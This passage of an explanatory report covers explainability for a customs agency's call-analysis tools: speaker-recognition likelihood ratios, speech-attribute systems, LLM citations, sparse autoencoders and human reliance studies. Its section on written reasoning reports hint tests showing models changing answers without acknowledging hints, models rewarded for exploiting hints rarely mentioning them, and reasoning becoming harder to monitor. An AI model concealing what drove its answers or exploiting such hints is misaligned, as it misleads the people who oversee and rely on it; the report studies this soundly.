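3. If the score is above a threshold, the software reports a match.

A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. Researchers usually report the equal error rate (EER). This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of different-speaker pairs wrongly accepted equals the share of same-speaker pairs wrongly rejected. Even an EER of 1% means many mistakes in a large search. If the agency compared 432 calls with 200 known voices at the EER threshold, it would get about 860 false matches.

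The investigator can't tell from a score of 0.62 what the two voices have in common, and highlighting the important moments barely helps. A highlight at 41 seconds marks a place in one recording, but doesn't show what that moment resembles in the other or how many other men sound like that. Attributions for speaker identity are also unreliable, as the tests on wav2vec2 showed. *ExPO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such heatmaps with the work of a forensic phonetician, who might point out that a vowel sounds northern English in both "come" and "number".

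### The likelihood ratio

Forensic scientists express the strength of a comparison as a likelihood ratio (LR):

LR = P(E | same speaker) / P(E | different speakers)

E is what they observed in the two recordings. The first probability depends on how much one person's voice varies from day to day. The second depends on how common the shared features are among other people who could have made the call. The ratio is high if both recordings contain a rare speech impediment, but it stays fairly low if both voices have an ordinary pitch, however closely they agree.

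Suppose a phonetician compares the customs call with the earlier recording on three traits.

| Observation | Probability if same speaker | Probability if different speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both voices are creaky | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Average pitch is similar | 0.75 | 0.30 | 2.5 |
| Speaking speed differs | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

If the traits are independent, the combined ratio is 4 × 2.5 × 0.5 = 5. The observations are five times as probable if the agent made the call as if somebody else did. This doesn't make it five times as likely as not that he was the caller, because that also depends on the other evidence:

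odds after the comparison = LR × odds before it

If 101 men could have made the call and no other evidence points to any of them, the odds that the agent made it start at 1 to 100. The voice comparison multiplies them by five, to 5 to 100, which is a probability of 4.8%. If other evidence had already made the odds even, the same comparison would raise the probability to 83%. The starting odds come from the rest of the case, so the voice software can't supply them.

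The traits in this example probably aren't independent, because creaky voices tend to be low. Suppose that when two different men both have creaky voices, their pitch is similar 60% of the time instead of 30%. Given the creakiness, the ratio for similar pitch is 0.75 / 0.60 = 1.25, and the combined ratio falls from 5 to 2.5. Multiplying the original ratios counts some of the evidence twice. The same error can exaggerate the evidence against a match if two related traits both differ.

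Most automatic systems avoid multiplying traits by starting from the similarity score. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) explains that these *score-based* systems treat the score as the evidence and convert it into a ratio through calibration, whereas *feature-based* systems work from the measurements themselves. A score-based system can therefore give the same ratio to two pairs of recordings with equal scores, even if one pair shares a much rarer kind of voice. Feature-based systems account for rarity, but Ben Amor (2024) points out that they don't show how much each feature contributed.

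### A separate ratio for each attribute

Ben-Amor and Bonastre (2022), in *BA-LR*, break the ratio into parts that an expert can examine one at a time. Their network describes each recording by a list of attributes that are either present or absent. Three numbers, adapted from forensic DNA analysis, describe how each attribute behaves:

- **Typicality** is how common the attribute is among speakers.
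- **Drop-out** is how often it is missing from one recording of a person who has it in others.
- **Drop-in** is how often the network detects it by mistake, for instance because of noise.

If detection were perfect, a shared attribute found in 10% of speakers would have a ratio of 1 / 0.1 = 10, and one found in half of them would have a ratio of 2. An attribute present in only one of the recordings would prove the speakers were different. The drop-out and drop-in rates allow for detection errors, so one bad recording can't rule out a match. The software then multiplies the ratios of all the attributes.

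In *Describing the phonetics in the underlying speech attributes*, Ben-Amor, Bonastre and colleagues (2023) trained a version with 205 attributes on about 6,000 speakers. Its EER on VoxCeleb1, a collection of recordings of well-known people, was 3.7%, compared with 1.37% for an opaque network of similar design.

A later test was much closer to the investigator's work. *Forensic speaker recognition with BA-LR* (Ben-Amor, Bonastre and van der Vloed, 2024) used telephone conversations by 302 Dutch men that the Netherlands Forensic Institute had recorded under realistic conditions. Some of the recordings went through a real police interception system. The ranges below cover different phones, locations and levels of background noise.

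| Recording | EER, ratios multiplied | EER, ratios weighted | EER, opaque network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headset | 0.4–1.2% | 0.5–1.9% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Distant microphone, as in a police interview | 2.1–4.3% | 2.4–2.8% | 1.4–1.6% |
| Intercepted telephone | 10.1–12.6% | 7.2–7.8% | 8.2–11.1% |

All three systems made far more errors on intercepted calls than on headset recordings. The weighted version did best on those calls, but the researchers had fitted its weights to Dutch recordings from the same device, an advantage the opaque network didn't have. They also reported only the best of 15 ways of splitting the data, which makes both versions of BA-LR look better than they are.

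The simple product was badly calibrated. The researchers measured this with a cost called Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [ average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-speaker pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-speaker pairs ]

The cost is high when the ratios strongly support the wrong conclusion. Software that gave every pair a ratio of 1, and so provided no evidence, would score 1. The simple product scored between 8.8 and 10.2 on the intercepted calls, far worse than providing no evidence. After calibration on other speakers' calls from the same device, it scored 0.38 to 0.45. Ben-Amor and colleagues give several possible causes, including the change of language, the poor recordings and remaining dependence between attributes.

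Their weighted version deals with the dependence by adding up logarithms of the ratios, each with its own weight:

log LR = α + Σ βᵢ × log LRᵢ

A penalty sets many of the weights β to zero, leaving between 101 and 128 attributes in use for the intercepted calls. A drawback of the weights is that an attribute's own ratio no longer shows its effect on the total. For example, an attribute with a ratio of 4 and a weight of 0.5 only doubles the total, so the investigator's screen should show the weighted contribution. The formula also permits negative weights, which could make a shared attribute count against a match.

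### Whether a network's attributes deserve names

The network found the 205 attributes itself, so they have numbers instead of names. To describe them, Ben-Amor and colleagues collected recordings with and without each attribute and took 88 acoustic measurements, covering properties such as pitch, loudness and formants. Formants are resonances of the throat and mouth that help distinguish one vowel from another. A decision tree then learned to predict from these measurements whether the attribute was present, and Shapley values showed which measurements the tree relied on.

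The trees classified 60 to 97% of their training recordings correctly, depending on the attribute, and their accuracy was about 11 percentage points lower on new recordings. A second statistical method selected about 80% of the same measurements. This suggests that the descriptions are fairly repeatable, but a list of measurements isn't yet a trait that a court would recognise. The researchers acknowledge that an expert still has to interpret the list.

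*Using gender, phonation and age to interpret automatically discovered speech attributes* (Millot, Ponchard and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach, using the attributes to predict familiar traits in about 520 short French recordings by 79 speakers.

| Trait | Guessing | All attributes | Ten most useful attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 50% | 86% | 91% |
| Age group (three) | 33% | 45% | 60% |
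| Creaky, breathy or ordinary voice | 33% | 49% | 41% |

Millot and colleagues conclude that the attributes encode sex directly and voice type only indirectly. The test set had just 16 speakers, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Even the result for sex doesn't justify calling any one attribute "male voice", because the attribute could respond to low pitch, which some women have and some men lack.

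Attributes linked to sex could also distort the combined ratio. Suppose five attributes all marked male voices and half of all speakers were men. Each shared attribute would have a ratio of about 2, and multiplying the five would give about 32, although the fact that both speakers are men justifies a ratio of only 2. If every possible caller were a man, that fact would have a ratio of 1, meaning it would not help identify the caller.

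### Starting from traits people already use

Developers can instead choose the traits in advance, as in a concept bottleneck for text. *Explainable Attribute-Based Speaker Verification* (Wu, Luu and colleagues, 2024) trains classifiers to estimate a speaker's sex, nationality, age and profession from the sound. A second model compares only these estimates to decide whether two recordings come from the same speaker.

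On 37,720 pairs of recordings from 40 VoxCeleb1 speakers, the best version had an equal error rate of 18%, compared with 1.8% for an opaque network. Perfect trait labels would have reduced the 18% only to 15%. Better classifiers therefore can't bring this design close to the opaque network's accuracy, since two American actors in their forties can share all four traits.

Wu and colleagues checked the explanations by measuring how often each trait estimate was right. In the best version, the estimates were right 99% of the time for sex but only 65 to 73% for the other traits, so a correct match could easily come with a wrong nationality or profession.

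Surprisingly, profession was the most useful single trait. The researchers treat it as a sign of social and educational background, but a classifier could also learn that politicians speak in echoing halls and actors in studios. The second model did better with the classifiers' probabilities than with their yes-or-no answers (18% EER instead of 23%), but some of that gain may come from leakage.

A richer set of traits may lose less accuracy. In *Vo-Ve*, Lee and Lee (2025) build an embedding from the probabilities of named voice attributes and report that it measures similarity about as well as conventional embeddings.

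ExPO, the system by Ma and colleagues, compares speech sounds instead of personal characteristics. Software first finds where each of 39 English sounds occurs in both recordings and puts anything it can't classify in one further category. The network averages its internal numbers over each sound, then combines these averages into the embedding. The analyst sees a similarity score for each sound as well as the final score. In one matching pair, the final score was 0.914, and the vowel in "but" scored 0.958.

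This reduces accuracy much less: the EER on VoxCeleb1 is 1.55%, compared with 1.28% for the same kind of network without the sound-by-sound layer. To check the explanation, Ma and colleagues averaged the similarities of the individual sounds and tested how well that average recognised speakers. Its EER was 6.8%, far lower than the 21.2% they got by doing the same with the ordinary network. But 6.8% is more than four times the EER of ExPO's final score, so the sound-by-sound scores leave out much of what the decision depends on.

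The software tracks which part of the recording each score came from, so the names of the sounds reliably identify the source of each score. They are a weaker guide to what the score measures. Training pulls all the sounds in a recording towards a common average, so the score for a vowel may partly reflect the whole voice. One of the most distinctive categories was the leftover one, which Ma and colleagues attribute to laughter, breathing and coughing, though it could include background noise too. An investigator also can't tell from a similarity of 0.958 whether two vowels share an accent, a pitch or something else.

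### CoLMbo-SV: a written report with measurements

*CoLMbo-SV* (Baali, Bisht and colleagues, 2026) lets the speaker network use everything it can detect in a voice and has a language model write a report on the comparison. The speaker network produces embeddings as usual, while separate software takes 18 measurements from each recording, including average pitch, formants, background noise and jitter (small irregularities in the vibration of the vocal cords). The language model receives the embeddings and measurements, describes how the voices compare, and ends with "same speaker" or "different speakers".

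The model was trained on 40,000 pairs of recordings, half of them American English read aloud and half from VoxCeleb2. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the example reports, and a program rejected any in which more than 20% of the numbers didn't match the measurements. Gemini already had the right answer for each pair, so the examples teach the model what a sound justification looks like but don't show how any network reached its decision.

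On VoxCeleb1, CoLMbo-SV had an EER of 0.99%. Its speaker network alone had an EER of 0.34%, so adding the report nearly tripled the error rate. The gap was wider on a second collection, where the EERs were 3.39% and 0.87%. The investigator would probably see more errors than these figures suggest, because researchers calculate an EER from the model's probabilities and set the threshold afterwards. In a sample of 600 pairs, the model's written conclusion was right 94% of the time.

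Baali and colleagues then asked two questions about the reports. The first was whether the reports described the recordings correctly. Overall, 82% of the numbers matched the measurements. A report contains about 100 numbers, so a typical one has roughly 18 that don't match, and only 0.2% of reports had no mismatches.

The researchers also tested whether the reports mentioned the traits that had influenced the model's decision. They identified the direction in the embeddings that corresponded to each trait, then calculated how strongly a small change in that direction would affect the model's verdict. For each pair of voices, they selected the three most influential traits. The reports mentioned 52.3% of these traits, but they also mentioned 49.6% of the top three traits for another pair chosen at random. The reports therefore mentioned much the same traits whichever voices the model had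 compared.

When the prompt named the three influential traits, the model still discussed exactly the same traits as it had without the instruction in 79% of cases. The reports also cite voice-onset time, the delay between releasing a consonant and starting to vibrate the vocal cords, although the embeddings contained almost no recoverable information about it. Baali and colleagues note that their test isn't conclusive because it estimates sensitivity without changing the voices themselves. It is still a more demanding check than the other systems here have had, and CoLMbo-SV did poorly on it.

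In one sample report, a version of the model trained only on read speech answered a question about breathiness by combining two measures of breathiness with one of whispering. It found no significant difference and concluded "same speaker, high confidence". Many people are about equally breathy, so this similarity is weak evidence of identity, and using two breathiness measures probably counts the same property twice. Baali and colleagues did not evaluate these confidence statements, and an investigator should ignore them.

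### Accent and sex as evidence

Accent and sex are easy to understand, but they describe groups. A report that the caller and the agent are both men with the same regional accent may sound like an identification, but it only narrows down who the caller could be. Error rates may also differ between groups. In tests by Wu and colleagues, one set of classifiers had a slightly higher error rate on nationality for speakers from India and Mexico.

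Directions for pitch and formants can also partly encode sex, because men and women differ in their averages for both. Baali and colleagues warn that their own directions may have this problem because they didn't analyse men and women separately. If a report attributes a match to "similar formants", the match might reflect little more than both speakers being men. Developers can test for this by repeating the analysis on men alone.

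How strongly a shared accent counts as evidence depends heavily on who else could have made the call. If 2% of Russian speakers have the caller's accent, a suspect who shares it could give a likelihood ratio of up to 50. If the caller must be one of the men who work at the port, and half of them come from the same region, the ratio is about 2. BA-LR's typicality figures come from VoxCeleb2, whose speakers mostly speak English, so they are a poor guide to which attributes are rare in a Russian phone call. The agency should calculate new figures from Russian-speaking men recorded on similar phone lines before it puts a likelihood ratio in the case file.

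## Explaining the outputs of large language models

The customs agency could replace its topic classifier with a large language model that labels each call, summarises it and answers questions about it. The model could also write reasons for each output, and these would be much easier to read than a list of weights or a coloured spectrogram. But it generates the reasons one token at a time, as it does the label, and they may have as little to do with the decision as CoLMbo-SV's reports on pairs of voices did.

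Suppose the investigator gives the model the English transcript and a case note that names the caller as a suspected smuggler. The model labels the transcript "smuggling arrangements" and can support that label in three ways.

| What the model writes | Example | What she can check | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reason after the label | "The caller offers cash and mentions shipping papers" | Whether the call contains these things | Whether they led to the label |
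| Reasoning before the label | A page of steps ending in the label | Whether each step is true and follows from the last | Whether the steps leave out something that mattered |
| A pointer to the source | "Half now and half afterwards", with a time in the recording | Whether the caller says this at that moment | Why the model chose the label |

If a model writes its reason after the label, the reason can't have influenced the label. It may still describe the cause correctly, but an analyst can't tell by reading it. Reasoning written before the label, often called a chain of thought, can influence the label because each new token depends on the earlier ones. However, it may be incomplete. For example, if a case note made the model more likely to choose the label "smuggling", the reasoning could discuss cash and containers without mentioning the note.

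The pointer is useful even if it reveals nothing about the model, because the recording can support her conclusion whatever produced the label.

A language model's output can seem convincing without showing what it is based on. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues had people rate 240 outputs on tasks such as deciding whether an approaching object was a ship. On five-point scales, the outputs averaged between 3.4 and 4.2 for plausibility and usefulness for action, but only 2.43 for showing sources, assumptions or reasoning. The raters agreed poorly, so these averages are weak evidence about any single output.

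### Testing written reasoning with hints

Researchers can't compare written reasoning with a known true account of the model's decision, so they create a cause themselves and check whether the reasoning mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a wrong answer, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. Keep the cases where the answer changed to the one in the hint.
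4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

In the customs call, the case note serves as the hint. If the investigator removes the note and the label changes to "ordinary freight", then the note influenced the label, and reasoning that mentions only cash was unfaithful.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They found that suggested answers and other biasing cues changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same after that, the model didn't depend on the altered part. How much the reasoning mattered varied greatly from task to task. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) treats both studies as evidence that written reasoning often justifies an answer after the fact.

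By 2025, developers were training "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before answering. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length does not indicate completeness. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints used them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

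Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 models whose weights are publicly available. The hints changed an answer in 10,276 scored cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. A second automatic method judged the same thing with a keyword search, backed by a panel of three models for cases where the search found nothing.

| Hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
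|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the grading software expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differed by 43 points when the hint was a professor's opinion. The keyword search accepted any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Young compared the methods with each other but not with human labels, so the exact rates are uncertain. He also ran each question only once without a hint. If a model was unsure and happened to switch to the hinted answer, the test would attribute the switch to the hint and might wrongly mark the reasoning as unfaithful.

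With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% for faithfulness, almost twice the rate in Anthropic's study. Young suggests the rate was higher because his hints were more explicit and the judging criteria were broader, and that the model may also have changed. A higher rate in one study than in another therefore can't show that a newer model's reasoning has become more faithful.

According to the same judge, the 12 models' rates of acknowledging hints ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to size. A high rate can also mislead a buyer. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged hints 68% of the time, but hints changed its answers about twice as often as they changed Seed-1.6-Flash's. Both models changed their answer without acknowledging the hint on roughly 14% of hinted questions.

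The text the investigator receives also matters. By a rough keyword count, mentions of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. If her software shows only the final answer and its short justification, she will miss most of these acknowledgements.

Newer models are not necessarily easier to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

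A model's reasoning can still be useful when it is incomplete. If the reasoning mentions the case note, the investigator has good reason to run the call again without the note, though she can't conclude from the lack of a mention that the note had no effect.

### How a model produces a citation

Most systems that cite sources use retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches a collection for relevant passages, numbers them and puts them in the prompt, and the model adds the number of the supporting passage after each claim. The model generates these numbers the same way it generates the rest of its answer, so it can cite the wrong passage.

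Software can also attach or correct citations after the model has written its answer. In one setting of *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), software matched citations to the closest passages in the sources, and the results were substantially better than the baseline. The study uses similarity of meaning as a proxy for faithfulness, but similarity is better evidence that a passage supports a claim than that the model used that passage.

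Some services return more precise references. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions one from Anthropic that gives the character positions of the cited text. If the transcript records when each word was spoken, the customs software could use those positions to add a button that plays the cited part of the call.

### How often the source supports the claim

Large language models fairly often cite sources that don't support their statements. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wu and others, in which 50 to 90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. When GPT-4o used web search, about 30% of its individual statements had no support.

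Onweller and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers tested 14 models on research questions that required web searches. They used software to check whether each link worked, then a language model to judge whether the page was relevant and supported the claim's facts. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
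| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who checked only that a few links were on the right topic would therefore get a much too favourable impression. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

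These figures may be too harsh. The software applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including some it may not have been meant to support. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) distinguishes partial support from no support when assessing citations in answers to biomedical questions. Two language models judged each citation from the cited paper's title and abstract, so they may have missed support in the body of the paper. The first judged that 41% of DeepSeek-V4's citations supported the claim, 46% supported part of it and 13% pointed to the wrong paper. The second put the wrong-paper share at 8%.

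A citation that supports only part of a claim is probably the greater danger for the investigator. Suppose the model writes that the caller will pay €20,000 in cash and cites "half now and half afterwards, in cash". The passage is real and confirms that the payment will be in cash, but nobody in the call mentions an amount. She would have to compare the claim with the passage word by word to notice this.

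The number of citations doesn't help her judge an answer either. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six chatbots on news questions. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its responses and was 85.0% accurate, while Gemini 3 Pro cited them in 84.7% and was 93.7% accurate. Six chatbots are too few to rule out a relationship between citation rate and accuracy, but a chatbot that cites sources more often isn't always more accurate.

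None of these studies used intercepted calls, and citing a transcript of a call has an extra weakness because the transcript may contain speech recognition errors. If the recogniser mishears a date as the nineteenth, and the model writes that the container arrives on the nineteenth, its citation will match the transcript even though the date is wrong. The citation therefore has to link to the recording, so that an analyst can check what was said.

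### Why a correct citation doesn't show the cause

A model may generate an answer from its training and then cite a passage that happens to agree. The citation is correct because the passage supports the claim, but it is unfaithful if the passage played no part in producing the answer. A reader can't tell from the output alone whether the model used the passage.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, therefore looked inside a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is. In one run the prompt included a document with the answer, and in the other an irrelevant document. After the answer, they compared the logits for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, and a full stop, which ends the sentence without one.

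They then used activation patching, which copies some of the network's internal numbers (its activations) from one run into the other. If this changes the model's preference for citing, the copied part affects the decision to cite. They measured the effect as

score = (D_patched − D_irrelevant) / (D_relevant − D_irrelevant)

where D is the bracket's logit minus the full stop's. If D is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one, a patch that raises −2 to 1 has a score of 3/6, or 0.5. It restores half the difference.

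Whether the model produced a citation depended on many parts of the network, starting with a match between names. An early layer marked "Uganda" in the document, and later layers carried this information to "Uganda" in the question. Changing the activations at that second "Uganda" could create or remove the citation, even though both runs used the same question. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a separate shortcut, running alongside the process that produces the answer, may determine whether the model cites.

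The researchers could also control the shortcut by multiplying the outputs of the relevant parts by 1.2, which restored more than 90% of missing citations with little effect on the answers. The evidence comes from one small model, and larger models may cite differently. Most of the questions also asked for only one fact. On questions that needed several documents, the same adjustment raised the share of fully correct citations only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

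If the recording contains the arrival date, it doesn't matter to the investigator whether the model cited that passage because it used the passage or because "container" appears in both her question and the transcript. The reason for the citation matters when she wants to know whether the label came from the call or from her case note, because the model can cite the call correctly and still have taken the label from the note.

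### Naming what happens inside a model

Another approach is to try to interpret the model's activations directly, rather than the text it writes. For each token, a layer produces a long list of numbers. As with BERT's features, a single number often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers can't label each number with one meaning. They use a sparse autoencoder to try to separate these numbers into features that each have one meaning.

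It is a small network that developers train on the activations of a model they have already built. It expands each list into a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero, then tries to rebuild the original:

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × Σ hⱼ

Here x is the original list, h the features and x̂ the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first part of the loss penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. λ sets the balance between them.

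Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a sparse autoencoder to a classifier of news articles. The autoencoder turned the 768 numbers for each token into 6,144 features. They allowed only eight features to be active for any token, instead of using a sparsity penalty. One feature responded to sports statistics and was active mostly in articles that the classifier correctly labelled "Sports".

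Training a sparse autoencoder doesn't name the features it learns. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) use a language model to describe each feature and then test the description. The model first reads ten snippets that activate the feature to different degrees and writes a description of up to 20 words. Then, given only that description, it ranks 50 other documents by how strongly they should activate the feature. The description's score is the correlation between this ranking and the true one.

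In the customs classifier, a feature described as "asks whether the line is working", with a large weight for "smuggling arrangements", would reveal the "Can you hear me?" problem. Researchers found a similar problem in a classifier for prompts about biological weapons. A feature for academic formatting wrongly counted as a sign of harmlessness, so dangerous prompts in that format could get past the classifier.

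A high-scoring description can still be too broad or miss rare uses of the feature. Five doctoral students who tried Kerrigan and colleagues' software liked it, but some couldn't interpret certain features or couldn't reproduce a feature's behaviour with their own sentences. They also wanted to see the whole article instead of a short snippet. All five did research on interpreting or explaining models, so an investigator would probably have more difficulty.

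### Named features as text classifiers

Once features have names, developers can build a readable classifier by giving each feature a weight, as in logistic regression on words. Dugan and colleagues did this to detect text written by AI, keeping only features whose descriptions scored at least 0.7. The table shows F1 scores, in per cent, on data similar to the training set and on two collections that are less similar to it, COLING and RAID.

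| Classifier | Similar texts | COLING test | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque network trained for the task | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Named features taken from that network | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |
| Named features from the model before that training | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Measurements of style, such as punctuation | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |

The classifier that used features from a model not trained for the task did best on the COLING test, but it replaces the opaque network instead of explaining it. The classifier that used the opaque network's own features was weak on that test, as the network was. It also did worse than the network when false alarms had to be rare, catching 64.5% of the AI-written texts in RAID at a false-alarm rate of 5%, compared with the network's 74.9%. An investigator searching for 20 calls among 10,000 would care more about this loss than about F1.

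The main comparison also leaves out a simple alternative, running logistic regression on the model's raw activations without an autoencoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. It simulated a practitioner with five ordinary methods, then added classifiers built on autoencoder features. Adding them slightly lowered average performance when data was plentiful and balanced, and brought no average gain when examples were few or one label was rare.

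On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, classifiers using the autoencoder features often did worse than logistic regression on raw activations. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", with the test texts in another language. The classifier used a feature for "mentions of living rooms" but also an irrelevant one for scientific equipment. Removing features whose descriptions looked irrelevant improved the results on this task and one other.

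Dugan and colleagues' good results on unfamiliar text may therefore come partly from using a model that had not been trained narrowly on the task. Kantamneni and colleagues also used simpler methods to match several of the autoencoders' other apparent benefits, such as finding faulty data. An agency should choose named features because it wants to read them, and compare them with the simple alternative before expecting better accuracy.

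### Features inside speech models

Researchers have begun to apply the same method to sound. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on two speech models, Whisper and HuBERT. Some features responded to laughter, whispering or background noise, and others to particular speech sounds. To name a feature, their software takes the moments of sound that activate it and joins them into two-second clips. One model captions the clips, and a language model combines the captions into a description.

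More than half the features reappeared when the researchers trained the autoencoder again with different random numbers. Many others might not reappear, so an agency shouldn't build a case on a single feature. Each concept also involved many features. Erasing one concept required removing 19 to 27% of the features, which is more than 1,100 in an autoencoder with 6,144 features.

The most practical use so far concerns invented speech. Whisper sometimes writes fluent sentences for recordings that contain only noise or music. If a truck idles for ten seconds in the customs call, Whisper might transcribe the noise as a sentence, and a language model could then quote that sentence as evidence.

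Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, tried to prevent false detections of speech by finding the features most closely linked to them and changing those features' values while Whisper was running. For the large version of Whisper, the share of non-speech recordings that its own filters accepted as speech fell from 87% to 27%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. These rates are based on Whisper's internal scores, not on checks of the transcripts for invented sentences. A developer could also detect the problem from the raw activations, without an autoencoder, but changing the autoencoder's features worked better for preventing it.

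### What the investigator can use today

Activation patching and sparse autoencoders remain tools for developers, since they require access to a model's internals. An agency that runs Whisper or another open model on its own computers could use them if it had engineers with the skills to do so. The investigator might then see a simple warning based on the result, such as "possibly no speech here", beside a line of the transcript.

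Analysts can already use source pointers. Software can check that a quotation appears word for word in the transcript, which catches invented quotations but not errors in the transcript itself. The analyst or a linguist then has to play the recording and check the whole claim against it, including any names, dates and amounts.

She can also run the hint test herself by giving the model the same transcript with and without the case note, several times each because its answers may vary. If it outputs "smuggling arrangements" in nine of ten runs with the note but two of ten without it, the label mostly reflects her suspicion, even if the model's written reasons don't mention the note. If the label stays the same, the note probably made little difference for this call, though another detail in the prompt could still have influenced the label.

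The model's written reasoning is most useful to the analyst as a list of things to check. A step such as "a new filling makes no sense in a container yard, so this may be a mistranslation" would give her a good question to ask the linguist, even if the step had no effect on the label.

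## Whether explanations help people decide better

An explanation can be faithful and repeatable without improving anyone's decisions. An investigator might ignore it, misread it, or treat it as a reason to stop checking. To test whether explanations improve decisions, researchers give people a task with known answers, vary the help they get, and count how often they are right.

### What a fair test needs

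To test whether highlighted words help investigators recognise smuggling calls, the customs agency would need a set of calls whose true labels it knows and four results to compare.

| Who decides | What the result is for |
|---|---|
| Investigator alone | Shows whether the software helps at all |
| Software alone | Shows whether the investigator adds anything |
| Investigator with label and score | Shows how much the bare output helps |
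| Investigator with label, score and highlights | Shows what the highlights add to that |

If the agency compared only the first and last rows, it would credit the highlights with any benefit that came from the label. Leaving out the software's own result is just as misleading. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviews eight studies in which people did better with software and explanations than they did alone. In all eight, the software alone did better still. For example, people predicting income categories were right 65% of the time alone and 73% with help, but the software alone was right 75% of the time.

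An average score can hide a problem, even with all four results. Suppose the classifier labels 80 of 100 calls correctly, and two groups of investigators review its labels.

| Group | Correct labels accepted (of 80) | Wrong labels overridden (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and score | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Label, score and highlights | 78 | 4 | 82 |

The highlights raise the average, but the investigators now catch 4 of the classifier's mistakes instead of 10. Appropriate reliance means accepting the output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, and the highlights improved only the first half of that. When there are two possible labels, a group's accuracy is

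accuracy = a × p + (1 − a) × q

Here a is the share of labels the software gets right, p is the share of correct labels people accept, and q is the share of wrong labels they override. If the smugglers change their vocabulary and a falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the group without highlights would be right about 73% of the time and the group with highlights about 67%. In a test on the old calls, the group with highlights would have done better.

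### Spotting fake hotel reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked crowd workers to tell genuine TripAdvisor hotel reviews from fakes written by other crowd workers. For each kind of help, 80 participants judged 20 reviews each.

The highlights came directly from the weight the classifier gave each word in its calculation. They marked the ten words with the largest weights in each review, with darker shading for larger weights, but didn't show which label a word supported.

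| Help given | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| Label and highlights | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the software is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| Software alone | 87.0% |

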